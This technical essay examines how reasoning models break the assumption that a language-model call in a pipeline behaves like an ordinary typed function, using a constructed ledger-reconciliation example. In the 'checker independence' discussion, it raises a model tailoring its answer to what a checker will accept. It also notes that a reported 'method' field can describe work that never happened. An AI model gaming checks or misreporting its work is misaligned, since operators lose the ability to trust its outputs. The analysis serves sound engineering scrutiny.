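# Extended reasoning inside a single model call: what it does to pipelines that treat the call as a function

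## Pipelines, model calls and reasoning models

A language-model pipeline is a program whose fixed code passes data through a series of steps, some of them calls to a language model. A support desk's pipeline might read an incoming email, ask a model which department should handle it, and open a ticket there. The code that opens the ticket relies on the model's reply much as it would on the result of any other function. Since late 2024, the model called has increasingly been a *reasoning model*, which may write pages of working, try several approaches and correct itself before it answers, all within one call. The code that makes the call may look the same as before.

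### What a model call returns

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the reply ends. The same input can therefore produce different replies.

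Text is also all that comes out. A model cannot itself open a file or send a payment. When people say that a model "uses a tool", they mean that it writes a request in an agreed format and that other software carries the request out. That software is the *harness*: the code around a model that parses its output, runs the tools it requests and returns their results. (Some providers also run tools on their own servers during the call, out of the pipeline's sight.)

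The University of Illinois course page *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools* describes using language models like any other function invocation, and shows how one question can lead to many calls. A simple chat product may make two calls for each question, one to write the answer and one to ask whether it contains anything harmful or false. In a longer version, the program first asks a model to reword the question, then asks which three web sources are likely to answer it. Ordinary code downloads those pages. Further calls summarise each page, write an answer from the summaries, check it, and reword it if the check finds a problem. Each of these requests to a model is a *component call*, which the pipeline treats as one step with one result.

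Code cannot easily extract a date or an amount from a free-text reply. Developers therefore declare a type, which lists the fields a result must have and the kind of value in each, and ask for a reply that fits it. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) calls this feature structured outputs and defines it as constraining the model's output to a type and format that the user specifies. In the example that opens OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, the type is a calendar event with a name, a date and a list of participants. The program sends the sentence "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday" and gets back an object with those three fields, which the next line of code can use directly. According to the guide, developers no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted replies, except when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches the output length limit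 before it finishes.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python function that goes a step further and hides the model from the code that calls it. The function's body contains no code, only a plain-language description of what it should do. When the program calls the function, a runtime puts the arguments and the description into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model, and parses the reply into the declared return type.

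A model call still differs from a regular function. *Harness as a Language* (2026), which proposes adding a model call named `invoke` to existing programming languages, explains the difference by where the implementation comes from. A programmer writes the body of a regular function once, and anyone can read it in the code, while the model writes the body of `invoke` anew each time the program calls it.

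### Who decides what happens next

Most pipelines follow a division of labour that Qi and colleagues spell out. Code does the looping, branching and error handling, which are correct only if they run exactly as specified. A model does the tasks that need judgement, such as summarising a text or deciding whether a complaint is urgent, because no specification determines the right output in advance.

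Their illustration is a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model in charge of the whole job may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth, or stop early. A three-line loop in ordinary code cannot make these mistakes, and it still calls the model for every summary. Their argument is that such errors compound. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a run of *n* decisions is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 50, that is about 0.61. A better model raises *p*, but while *p* is below one, it cannot guarantee the right sequence of steps as a loop does.

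The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Qi and colleagues draw. At *p* = 0.9999, all fifty decisions come out right 99.5 percent of the time, which many businesses would accept. If the model corrects some of its own mistakes, the decisions are not independent and the success rate is higher than the calculation suggests. Qi and colleagues also tested an agent that keeps the loop in code and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the judgements. On three task areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it completed 86.8 percent of tasks within 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1 percent with up to 100 steps. The comparison is between two whole agents, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from moving the loop into code.

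The usual names for the two arrangements come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. In a *workflow*, predefined code paths direct the models and tools, while in an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. In a blog entry of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the term "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition, and praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating theirs and keeping to it.

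Several of the workflow patterns in the post appear in almost any pipeline. Prompt chaining feeds the output of one call into the next, with an optional check in code between them. In routing, a model classifies an input and code sends it down the matching branch. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call produces an answer, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. *Agent system design patterns*, documentation from the data-platform company Databricks, calls the fixed end of the range a deterministic chain, in which the developer decides which components run, in what order and with which parameters. It describes this pattern as the most predictable and the easiest to audit. It also places designs on a continuum, which includes mostly fixed chains that let the model choose tools within a single step.

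Both classifications sort systems by what chooses the next call or tool. They depend much less on what happens inside a call once it has started. Qi and colleagues treat this as an advantage. In their approach, the program controls the path from step to step, while within a step the model may use any tool, prompt or skill the task needs. This freedom mattered little when the model simply wrote out its answer.

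### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it gives its answer. The model still produces one token after another, but its answer draws on the chain of thought.

According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model uses its working to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the ones that turn out to be wrong. A model that answers in a single pass must get everything right the first time. In Anthropic's sample, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It works through the divisions (1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21) before writing a reply that gives 21. The working gets much longer on harder problems. OpenAI's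 developer guide puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

Developers had long been able to get a plain model to show its steps by asking. In 2024 the training changed. That September, OpenAI (2024) published the system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for o1, a series of models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning lets a model make many attempts at a task, scores them, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Mathematics and programming suit it well because a program can check the final result, so training can reward a correct result without prescribing how the model reaches it. If making a second attempt or checking the arithmetic leads to the right answer more often, training makes the model do so more often, without anyone having to write examples.

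According to the system card, o1 learned in training to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reports that backtracking and self-checking emerged spontaneously from reinforcement learning in o1, its successor o3 and DeepSeek's R1. This matters for pipelines because nobody wrote the procedure down. A developer can read the seven or eight steps of the Illinois example in the source code, but a reasoning model may go through just as many inside one call, in an order that depends on the input.

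With o3 and o4-mini, the stages began to include actions. OpenAI describes these models as using tools within their chains of thought, for instance to search the web or analyse data in Python.

Reasoning systems were mainstream by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes them as substantially better at hard mathematics, coding and scientific tasks. The report illustrates the effect with a model called s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions rose as it used more computation on each response. These gains gave providers good reason to make reasoning the default.

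### The same code with a different model behind it

A developer can turn on reasoning without asking for it, by changing one line. Anthropic's *Migration guide* shows how to move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 by replacing the model name. A request that does not mention thinking runs without it on Opus 4.8, but on Opus 5 the same request uses what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how long to reason.

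Turning reasoning off is also getting harder. Anthropic's documentation lists several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, that reject requests to turn thinking off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". Reasoning is not limited to hard problems, either. OpenAI's *Deployment checklist* suggests low reasoning effort, which is still some reasoning, for extraction, routing and classification, the steps that make up most pipelines.

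Some changes do break programs. A program that treats the first block of the reply as the answer fails on Claude Opus 5, where the first block may hold reasoning instead. OpenAI tells developers moving to its GPT-6 models to remove sampling settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), whenever reasoning is on. These problems tend to be obvious, and a wrapper like the one Qi and colleagues describe can handle them in one place. Other changes are harder to notice and leave the function's name, inputs and declared return type as they were. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium reasoning effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request that omits the setting still succeeds after the switch to Fable 5.2, and that the change shows up only in cost, latency and results.

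### A step that reconciles two accounts

A small constructed example makes it easier to see what is at stake. A company keeps a ledger, its own list of money received and spent, and every month its bank sends a statement. Someone has to match the two. A developer turns the job into a component call:

```
@model_call
def reconcile(ledger, statement) -> {balanced, difference, method}:
    """Match the ledger entries to the bank statement.
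    Report whether the two balance, the amount by which
    they differ, and the method used to match them."""
```

The job needs judgement because the two records rarely match row by row. Suppose the ledger shows two customer payments, 1,200.00 and 800.00, and the statement shows a single deposit of 1,985.00. A bookkeeper would guess that the bank combined the payments and kept a fee of 15.00 not yet entered in the ledger. A good result would set `balanced` to false and `difference` to 15.00, and record in `method` that the step matched one deposit to two payments and found an unrecorded fee. A more cautious developer might have the model return only the matches and do the subtraction in code. Here the model does both within the call, so the pipeline receives a figure that its own code did not compute.

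After the call, a checker decides whether to accept the result. Here the checker is a few lines of ordinary code. It confirms that all three fields are present, that `difference` is a number, and that `balanced` is true exactly when `difference` is zero, but it doesn't compare the result with the ledger. If the result fails, the pipeline calls `reconcile` again with the reason for the rejection added to the prompt. If it passes, the next step closes the month's accounts or sends the discrepancy to a person.

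This pipeline is an illustration that nobody has deployed or measured. In Anthropic's terms it is a workflow, because the code, not the model, chooses every step. Suppose the developer switches to a reasoning model by changing the model name. The new model might match the entries one way, find a gap, try a second theory and settle on a third, and the pipeline would still receive three fields. The developer built everything around `reconcile` on assumptions about how such a step behaves, and the question is which of them still hold when the model deliberates within it.

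## What a pipeline assumes when it treats a model as a function

The declaration of `reconcile` lists two inputs and three output fields, but the code that uses the result also depends on properties the type doesn't specify. If the program calls `reconcile` once for the monthly report and again for the audit file, the two results must agree. The call must also finish before the books close and leave the ledger unchanged. Programmers seldom need the type to specify these properties for ordinary functions, because they can read the body or trust whoever wrote it.

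Databases partly solve this problem by labelling functions. A database can skip, repeat or reorder function calls, so it requires information about how a function behaves as well as what it returns. PostgreSQL lets programmers supply this in a separate label, which its *Function Volatility Categories* calls "a promise to the optimizer". A function labelled IMMUTABLE always gives the same result for the same arguments, so the database may compute it once and reuse the value. A VOLATILE function can do anything, including changing the database, and unlabelled functions count as VOLATILE. Google Cloud's *Function volatility* describes a similar scheme for the Spanner database. The language-model frameworks discussed below have types but no such label.

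### The six parts of the function assumption

The *function assumption* is the working belief that a pipeline can rely on a component call as it would on an ordinary function, on the strength of the declared input and output. It has six parts:

- *Typed output*: every call that completes returns a value of the declared type.
- *Repeatability*: calls with the same input return the same value, or values that follow a probability distribution the developer knows.
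- *No outside effects*: the call changes nothing except by returning its value. (Logs and the bill don't count.)
- *Bounded cost*: before making the call, the developer can state a limit on its time and price that is low enough to plan with.
- *Visible failure*: when the call cannot do its task, the pipeline receives something it cannot mistake for a result, such as an error.
- *Checker independence*: if the task stays the same, a different checker would not change the answer.

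The last of these, checker independence, means that the substance of an answer doesn't depend on what will pass a check. The format can, because a schema is also a checker and the answer ought to follow it. This assumption would fail if `reconcile` reported a difference of 15.00 when later code recomputes the totals, and 0.00 when nothing does. Ordinary code can behave this way too. In 2015 US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. But a programmer had to write that branch, and an inspector with the source code could find it.

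The table applies the six parts to four kinds of call.

| | Ordinary code | Plain model call | Reasoning call | Reasoning call with provider-side tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed output | Compiler or runtime check enforces it | Provider or parser can enforce it | Enforceable for the answer; the reasoning has no declared type | Enforceable for the answer; neither the reasoning nor the tool results have a declared type |
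| Repeatability | Holds unless the code reads a clock, a random number or outside data | Replies vary; repeated calls show by how much | Replies vary, and so do the routes to them | Replies also vary with what the tools return that day |
| No outside effects | Depends on the code, which a developer can read | Holds: the call only produces text | Holds: the call only produces more text | Fails: tools run searches or programs during the call |
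| Bounded cost | Often predictable; a timeout covers the rest | A cap on reply length gives a usable limit | A cap exists, but most calls may cost far less | The number and speed of tool runs add to the variation |
| Visible failure | Holds where the programmer raises errors | Malformed replies show; wrong ones do not | Same as a plain call; the answer need not mention failed attempts | A tool can also fail without the pipeline's code noticing |
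| Checker independence | Holds unless somebody writes a branch for the checker | Wording about the check can sway the reply | The model can also work out what the check will accept | The model may also be able to test an answer before returning it |

Typed output changes least from left to right in the table, and developers can enforce it most easily. A program that tests only the type will therefore detect little change when a reasoning model replaces a plain one. The table also separates reasoning from acting. A call that reasons for ten thousand tokens without tools affects the outside world no more than one that replies with a single word.

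Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, writes some of these assumptions down as mathematics. λ_A is a small formal language for describing agents, in which a model call is a function from one string to another. Liu restricts the analysis to a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and treats the reply as fully determined by the input. Liu also assumes that every call finishes. From this follows a limit on cost: a loop of at most *n* rounds costs at most *n* times the price of the most expensive call in it. With 20 rounds and calls at $0.01, that is $0.20. (Liu's own tests allow for twice as many calls, because each round contains a call to the model and a call to a tool. One 20-round agent had an allowance of 40 calls and made 15.)

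Reasoning models make these assumptions hard to satisfy or hard to use. Developers cannot set the temperature to zero on OpenAI's GPT-6 models while reasoning is on. The cost limit still holds, but the length of the reasoning varies so much that a limit based on the longest possible call may be a hundred times the cost of a typical one, which is little help in setting a budget.

### The reasoning as a hidden variable

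Let *x* be the input to a reasoning call, *y* the answer and *z* the chain of thought. The model writes *z* first, with a probability that depends on *x*. It then writes *y*, with a probability that depends on both *x* and *z*. To get the overall probability of an answer, one adds up the contributions of every chain of thought that could have come before it:

```
p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)
```

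Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use this formula to derive methods for training reasoning models.

The sum doesn't show how each run reached its answer, as some invented numbers for `reconcile` illustrate. Suppose that in 70 percent of runs the model's reasoning includes the possibility that one bank deposit combines two customer payments, and these runs report the correct difference of 15.00 with probability 0.95. The other 30 percent consider only one-to-one matches and report 15.00 with probability 0.40, perhaps by subtracting the totals. The overall probability of a correct figure is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. About 15 percent of the runs that report 15.00 (0.12 out of 0.785) considered only one-to-one matches. The pipeline can't distinguish these runs by their figure, although their method is more likely to go wrong on next month's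 accounts.

The declaration of `reconcile` describes *x* and *y* but not *z*. The `method` field is part of *y*, though it may look like an entry for *z*. The model writes this field after the reasoning, and nothing in the formula forces it to match what the reasoning did, so it can describe work that never took place and still pass a type check.

A developer cannot calculate the sum either, because there are far too many possible chains of thought. Zhou and colleagues call the training objective built on it intractable and use approximations. A developer can instead estimate p(y|x) without access to *z* by running the same call many times and counting the answers. With a hundred runs of the example, the estimated success rate would fall within about eight percentage points of 78.5% nineteen times out of twenty. But the estimate applies only to that ledger and statement, because next month's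 accounts are a new *x*.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish p(y|x), summed over the reasoning, from the probability that the same model gives *y* without reasoning first. The two can differ even though the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are identical. So a team that tested a step with reasoning off measured a different distribution from the one it gets with reasoning on.

Treating written reasoning as a hidden variable is older than today's reasoning models. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses nearly the same sum, but a fixed rule takes the reasoning to an answer, so training changes only how the model generates the reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the model also generates the answer. That answer can usually be expected to follow from the reasoning, but the formula allows it not to.

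What happens to *z* after the call ends depends on the software. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for Modular's inference platform, describes returning the reasoning text separately from the answer. Other programs discard it, such as DeerFlow, an open-source research agent that strips reasoning blocks from replies before using them. *z* also need not be text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) analyses models that put a fixed number of internal states between the prompt and the answer. These states are lists of numbers that nobody can read as sentences. One of the models, COCONUT, learns to use them by gradually replacing parts of a written chain of thought. Each state follows from the previous ones without any random choice, so the intermediate steps are fully repeatable and the sum has a single term.

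### Randomness, search and aims

Programmers have long used functions that are unpredictable, search for an answer, or do both, without calling them agents. These properties therefore don't explain what is new about a reasoning call, and they aren't enough to make it an agent.

Two calls to a random number generator can return different results, yet the generator satisfies repeatability as defined above because the developer knows the distribution exactly. (Fixing the starting value, or seed, reproduces the whole sequence.) PostgreSQL gives the same label, VOLATILE, to its `random()` function and to a function that deletes customer records. The label is good enough for deciding whether the database may reuse an old result, but it would be a poor guide to which function needs supervision. A program can also be perfectly repeatable and still delete the same files every time it runs. Setting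 a model's temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, makes its choices more consistent but not safer.

A database query planner searches for a way to answer a query. A query in the language SQL describes which rows the user wants but not how to find them. If the answer requires combining ten tables one after another, there are 3,628,800 orders in which to do it. The planner estimates how much work many of the alternatives would take and picks one that should take little. Every plan it may choose returns the same rows, so a bad choice wastes time but does not corrupt the answer. The well-known exception is row order. Unless the query asks for sorted rows, different plans can return them in different orders, and programs that have come to depend on one order break when the planner switches plans. In the terms used above, *y* revealed something about *z* that the specification didn't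 cover.

A SAT solver searches much harder. It takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values that satisfy it. For "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", one solution is A true, B false, C true. With 300 variables, there are more possible combinations than atoms in the observable universe. The solver guesses values, backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, and records what caused it. A reasoning model's work could be described in much the same way.

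People use SAT solvers as tools because their answers can be checked against an exact specification. The values either satisfy the formula or they don't, and checking them takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to find them. If no solution exists, many solvers can produce a proof of that for a separate, simpler program to check. A second run might return A false, B true, C false instead, which would serve the caller equally well because both answers meet the specification. The solver may not have a bounded running time in practice, since some formulas take longer than anyone will wait. Callers set a time limit and accept "unknown" as a possible result, so they can at least see when the solver has failed.

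Nobody can check a chess engine's move this way, because in most positions there is no quick proof that a move is the best one, and the specification "play well" is vague. The engine is safe to call because its output can do so little. It returns one of a few dozen legal moves, ordinary code can confirm that the move is legal, a clock limits the search, and the worst outcome is a lost game. Developers can also measure the engine's strength over thousands of games played under the same rules that will apply when they use it.

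The chess engine is also the best test of whether searching amounts to having aims. In the sense that matters to a pipeline, an aim is an outcome that the system pursues by any means open to it, including means the caller never asked for. The engine has something like a goal, because its search ranks positions by how good they are for one side. But it has no aim in this sense, because it generates only legal moves and scores only board positions, so its search never includes distracting the opponent or stopping the clock.

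A reasoning model's candidates are pieces of text that no programmer has listed in advance. While working on `reconcile`, the model can consider whether the deposit combines two payments, but also who will read the result and what the checker is likely to accept. So the argument that a chess engine is safe because its search cannot leave the board does not apply to a reasoning call. This does not show that the model has aims, since a model that tries five ways of matching a ledger may be doing nothing more than that.

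Only some tasks allow a model's output to be checked the way a SAT solver's can be. In the more cautious version of `reconcile`, which returns only the matches, code could also confirm that each entry appears exactly once, however the model found the matches. But code couldn't confirm from these two records that the missing 15.00 is a bank fee, because one of the customers may have paid too little. The instruction to match the entries doesn't settle which explanation is right, and if the next step books the amount as a fee, a wrong guess ends up in the accounts.

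Some designs give a model the same safeguards as a solver. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which the programmer writes an unambiguous specification, a model inside the compiler writes the implementation, and a verifier checks that the implementation is functionally correct. The model can reason for any length of time, because the verifier rejects incorrect programs. But the verifier guarantees only that a program meets the specification. It does not check performance, which is left entirely to the model, so two programs that pass could give identical results but take very different times to run.

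A type specifies much less than that. Suppose the model overlooks the fee and returns `balanced` as true, `difference` as 0.00, and `method` as "matched all entries by amount". This output passes the checker because the first two fields agree, but it is false. Liu's formal system has the same limit. It guarantees that a correctly typed agent either returns a value of its declared type or stops with a defined error, but the declared type of a plain model call is a string, and every possible reply is a string.

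### Frameworks that hide the implementation

Popular tools for building pipelines treat a model call as a function by design. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework in which developers declare each call with a *signature*, which names the inputs and outputs, as in `question -> answer`, and leaves the wording of the prompt to the framework. The developer passes the signature to a *module*, which returns a function that the program can call. The basic module, `Predict`, makes one model call. Replacing `Predict` with `ChainOfThought` makes the model reason step by step before answering, while the function keeps the same inputs and answer field. Another module, `ReAct`, alternates between reasoning and using tools.

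The published code for ChainOfThought is only a few lines long. It copies the developer's signature, inserts an extra output field called `rationale` before the answer, and calls Predict on the copy. In terms of the formula, this adds *z* to the copy and leaves the developer's signature with only *x* and *y*.

DSPy's current documentation keeps this arrangement. *Signatures in depth* calls the signature a "declarative contract" between program and model, and leaves the module to determine how many model calls to make, what to reason about and when to stop. The page says this makes it easy to compare modules on the same task, which is true for experiments. But repeatability, side effects and cost all depend on the module, so a developer can't determine them from the signature alone.

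When a reply contains typed output, DSPy tries to repair malformed data, then tries to read it as a Python value, and finally validates it against the declared type. According to DSPy's *Adapters*, the framework extracts reasoning that comes from the model itself in a separate step, before it parses the declared fields.

DSPy signatures also differ from ordinary function signatures. Consistently renaming a parameter doesn't change what an ordinary function computes, but DSPy puts field names in the prompt, and Khattab and colleagues rely on the model treating a field called `question` differently from one called `answer`. The order of the fields also changes the prompt. If a developer declares an output without a type and the model returns nothing for it, Predict can turn the missing value into an empty string. Because an empty string is valid, the next step may not detect the failure.

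*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the implementation a configuration setting. Its *interface* looks like the first lines of a Python function, with a name, typed inputs, an output type and a description of what the function should do. A developer can bind it to ordinary Python code, a single model call, a call that writes a program and runs it, or an agent loop with tools, without changing the calling code.

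When a model reasons at length, each token depends on all the tokens before it, whereas conventional software consists of parts that a programmer can understand separately. Kumar and colleagues try to restore that separation by moving subtasks into "pseudo-tools", model calls that see only the part of the context they need.

The experiment tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks with three bindings: a single call, a fixed workflow and an agent loop. The workflow and the agent loop had the same tools, and the single call had none. The table gives the share of correct results and the cost per 100 examples for three of the tasks and for the average.

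| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75, $0.12 | 0.32, $0.95 | 0.62, $0.14 |
| Looking up facts about penguins in a table | 0.63, $0.21 | 0.72, $0.54 | 0.93, $0.05 |
| Work in simulated medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87, $0.64 | 0.69, $0.65 | 0.00, $0.22 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64, $0.70 | 0.56, $1.66 | 0.47, $0.44 |

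The averages probably make the fixed workflows look better than they are. The team developed those workflows by hand over about six weeks, while the agent loop ran on a default prompt, and better prompts raised the single call to 0.56. The model is also well behind current ones. The spread within each row matters more for the function assumption than which binding scores highest. On the medical task, the same declaration covers an implementation that is right 87 percent of the time and one that is never right. On FinQA, the agent loop costs almost eight times as much as the fixed workflow and gets fewer than half as many answers right.

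Kumar and colleagues also had to distinguish visible failures from well-typed mistakes. To save money, they had a model write Python functions to replace some of the pseudo-tools. A function could return nothing when it did not apply, and the workflow then used the original model call. The workflow could not recover from a wrong answer, so the team kept a function only if such errors were rare on examples it had not seen.

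### What programs check in practice

A framework can leave these matters to the developer, who may add checks around each call. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well developers do this at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. It describes each call by its *contract*: what must be true before the call, what the request must specify, and what must be true of the reply before the program uses it. The body of an ordinary function can guarantee the last condition, but with a model call it is guaranteed only where the program checks it.

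Such a study is difficult because a missing check leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to list the conditions the call needed. A third extracted the conditions that the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results, in full or in samples. The program had checks both before and after the call at 82 percent of the call sites, but it met every condition on the list at only 5.3 percent.

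The second figure is strict, because one incomplete check is enough to fail a call site. Of all the conditions on the lists, 39 percent had partial coverage and only 15 percent had none. Other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different lists. Still, the typical call site met just a third of its conditions, and conditions on replies were met least often, with 72 percent not fully met. Programs were better at checking a reply's form, such as whether it parses, than its meaning, such as whether a proposed action was one of the available actions. Some did not check the form either, and the studied systems stated 268 formatting rules only in the prompt, although ordinary code could have tested them.

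Some pipelines check a model's reply only loosely. STORM, a system that writes long articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either exactly "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program then treats any reply that doesn't begin with "No" as approval, including one that begins with a lowercase "no" or one in which the model declines to answer.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the safeguard returns the same value as it does for an approval. Later code would block the action if the safeguard reported an error, but it never does. The returned value always has the right type, and the program cannot distinguish a real approval from an unusable reply or a failed request.

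A person reading the replies might catch some of this, but 71 percent of the outputs that Weng and colleagues traced went only to program code or other models.

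## What happens during the call: time, cost and repeatability

When the pipeline runs `reconcile`, it sends one request and waits for one response. Meanwhile, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and the provider's servers may run programs for it. The time, price and answer can all differ between calls, even when the ledger and the statement are the same.

### From the request to the usage figures

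The request contains the instructions, the two records and the declared type. Two further settings, the effort level and a cap on output tokens, influence how long the model reasons. OpenAI's effort levels range from "none" to "max", although some models accept only part of the range. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance and the cap as a hard limit on reasoning and answer combined. Neither setting fixes the amount of reasoning. In one comparison in *Scientific Agents* (2026), the provider kept returning reasoning tokens even though the requests asked for minimal thinking.

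The model then reasons, unless it classifies the request as simple enough to answer directly. On `reconcile` it might check for a duplicate payment, reject that explanation, and then try adding two payments together. Such changes of direction are common. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) analysed 6,023 responses from reasoning models and found an average of 106 "thinking tokens" in each, most often the word "wait". Some introduce a useful correction, but others start a cycle of self-checking that makes no progress.

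Finally, the model writes the three fields, and the provider returns them with a status and a count of the tokens used. In Anthropic's sample usage record, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for all 348, even if the response shows only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a similar proportion in practice, with reasoning making up 86 percent of the 1.33 million output tokens from test calls to a Qwen model.

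### The tool loop moves to the provider

Developers used to let a model use tools by writing a loop in the harness that ran the requested tools and returned the results until a reply contained no more requests. In *Inner Loop Agents*, Kellogg explained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini by imagining this loop inside the model call, where the model can alternate between thinking and using tools without returning to the developer's code. Kellogg added that it hardly matters which machine runs the tools, and that the important change was training models with tools in the loop.

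The providers now run the loop as a service. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how it works at OpenAI. The model proposes shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). OpenAI's servers run them in a container, an isolated workspace with its own files, and return the output to the model. The service repeats this until the model replies without proposing a command. If a program crashes, a model using OpenAI's Python tool can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works.

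With such a tool, `reconcile` could write a program that tries every combination of payments, run it, fix a bug and run it again. The response lists the commands and their output, but a pipeline that reads only the typed answer ignores them.

The pipeline still has to handle parts of the loop. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the server stops after ten rounds by default and returns a response marked as paused, and the pipeline must send that response back so the model can finish. If the model was working with files in a container, the pipeline must also return the container's identifier, or the files are lost. When the model requests one of Anthropic's tools and one of the developer's own at the same time, Anthropic's tool doesn't run until the developer's has returned a result. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the only sign of this is a tool request without a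 matching result. A failed web search is also easy to miss, because the error arrives inside a response that reports success.

Such a call's tool settings determine whether it can affect anything outside itself, so a developer has to check them. A web search always sends a query to someone else's server. Shell commands are more restricted by default. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the container has no outbound network access until an administrator approves a list of domains and the request includes them. Hosted containers on Microsoft's Azure have no outbound access at all. Where network access is available, a developer could let the shell reach the bank's systems and supply a key. OpenAI shows the model a placeholder instead of the key, but the bank still receives a request with the key's full permissions.

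### How widely cost and time vary

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) measured the cost of single calls without tools on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, with a cap of 64,000 output tokens. The table shows the results for three models when the requests did not specify an effort setting.

| Model | Correct answers | Median cost | 95th percentile | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
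| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.018 | $0.051 | $0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.041 | $0.244 | $0.533 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.105 | $0.727 | $1.989 |

Fable 5's most expensive call cost 19 times as much as its median call, even though all 30 inputs had the same type and came from the same competition. Competition problems are harder than most pipeline steps, and the dollar cost of routine steps probably varies less. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found that token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty in nearly all the models tested.

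Token use may depend on whether the model has seen a problem before, as well as on the problem's difficulty. In Moon's preliminary tests, Sonnet at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 competition in about ten tokens each, too few to include any reasoning. The problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition took 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon suspects that the model had seen the older ones in training. A developer who tests a pipeline on well-known examples could therefore underestimate its cost.

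Sonnet 5's documented default is high effort, so asking for high effort explicitly should make no difference. But in 150 pairs of calls, those with the explicit request cost an average of one cent more ($0.080 against $0.070), with a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Moon detected no difference in accuracy. Either the default is not quite as documented, or the cost difference is due to chance, which is possible even with 150 pairs.

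Costs are even less predictable on longer tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical runs of coding agents differed in token use by up to a factor of 30. In its own measurements, the spread in cost grew almost in proportion to the average, so the cheapest configurations were also the most predictable. Models without reasoning can also generate excessive output. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning produced 870,000 tokens on a benchmark where the reasoning version needed 48,000, probably because the non-reasoning version failed to stop.

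Time is harder to compare, because it also depends on how busy the provider is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, reports that a reasoning model can take minutes on a single call. A service with a 30-second timeout would treat such a call as a failure.

### When the limit comes before the answer

A cap on tokens keeps the cost down, but it can stop the model before it writes any answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a cap of 256 tokens. On average, the model used all 256 on reasoning, leaving none for an answer, and it scored 8.4 percent. The score wasn't zero, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, the score was 52 percent with a cap of 256 tokens, which cut off 59 percent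 of replies. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the score was 93 percent and almost every reply finished.

This can happen to a pipeline that changes models and keeps its old cap. `reconcile` needs perhaps a hundred tokens for its three fields, so a cap of 500 would have seemed ample for a plain model. For a reasoning model, OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. The 500-token cap will probably cut off the hardest inputs first, because they take the most reasoning. If the developer tests on easy months, the failures will start when a month has many combined payments and unexplained fees.

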